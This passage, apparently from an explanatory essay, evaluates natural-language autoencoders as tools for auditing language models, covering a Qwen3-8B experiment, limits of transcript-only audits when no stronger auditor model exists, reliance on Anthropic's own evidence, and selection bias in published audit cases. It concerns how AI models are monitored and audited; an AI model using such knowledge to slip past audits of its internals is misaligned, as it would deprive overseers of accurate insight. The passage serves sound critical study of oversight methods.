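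An auditor also needs to know what a reader adds to the transcript. Bazzani and Mossing had Qwen3-8B guess when a book was written, a blogger's age and an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the questions, Qwen did better with an NLA's descriptions of its own activations than with the text itself. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when both had only the text, which left less for an NLA to add. The transcript alone may be enough when the auditor is a much stronger model than the target, but developers auditing their most capable model don't have a stronger one to read it.

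Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which developed the Claude NLAs, trained the models they read and built the agents and grader for the benchmark. Mossing works there, and Bazzani did the research in an Anthropic fellowship. Outsiders can't repeat the audits because they can't access Claude models' activations. They can test the NLAs Anthropic has released for open models, as Denamganaï and Dingeto did when they found that false details barely affected reconstruction.

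Outsiders also can't tell how Anthropic selected its cases. A case in which the NLA helped auditors find faulty training data is more likely to appear in a paper than one in which it produced nothing useful or misled them. To estimate how often the tool helps, outsiders would need a record of every investigation that used it.
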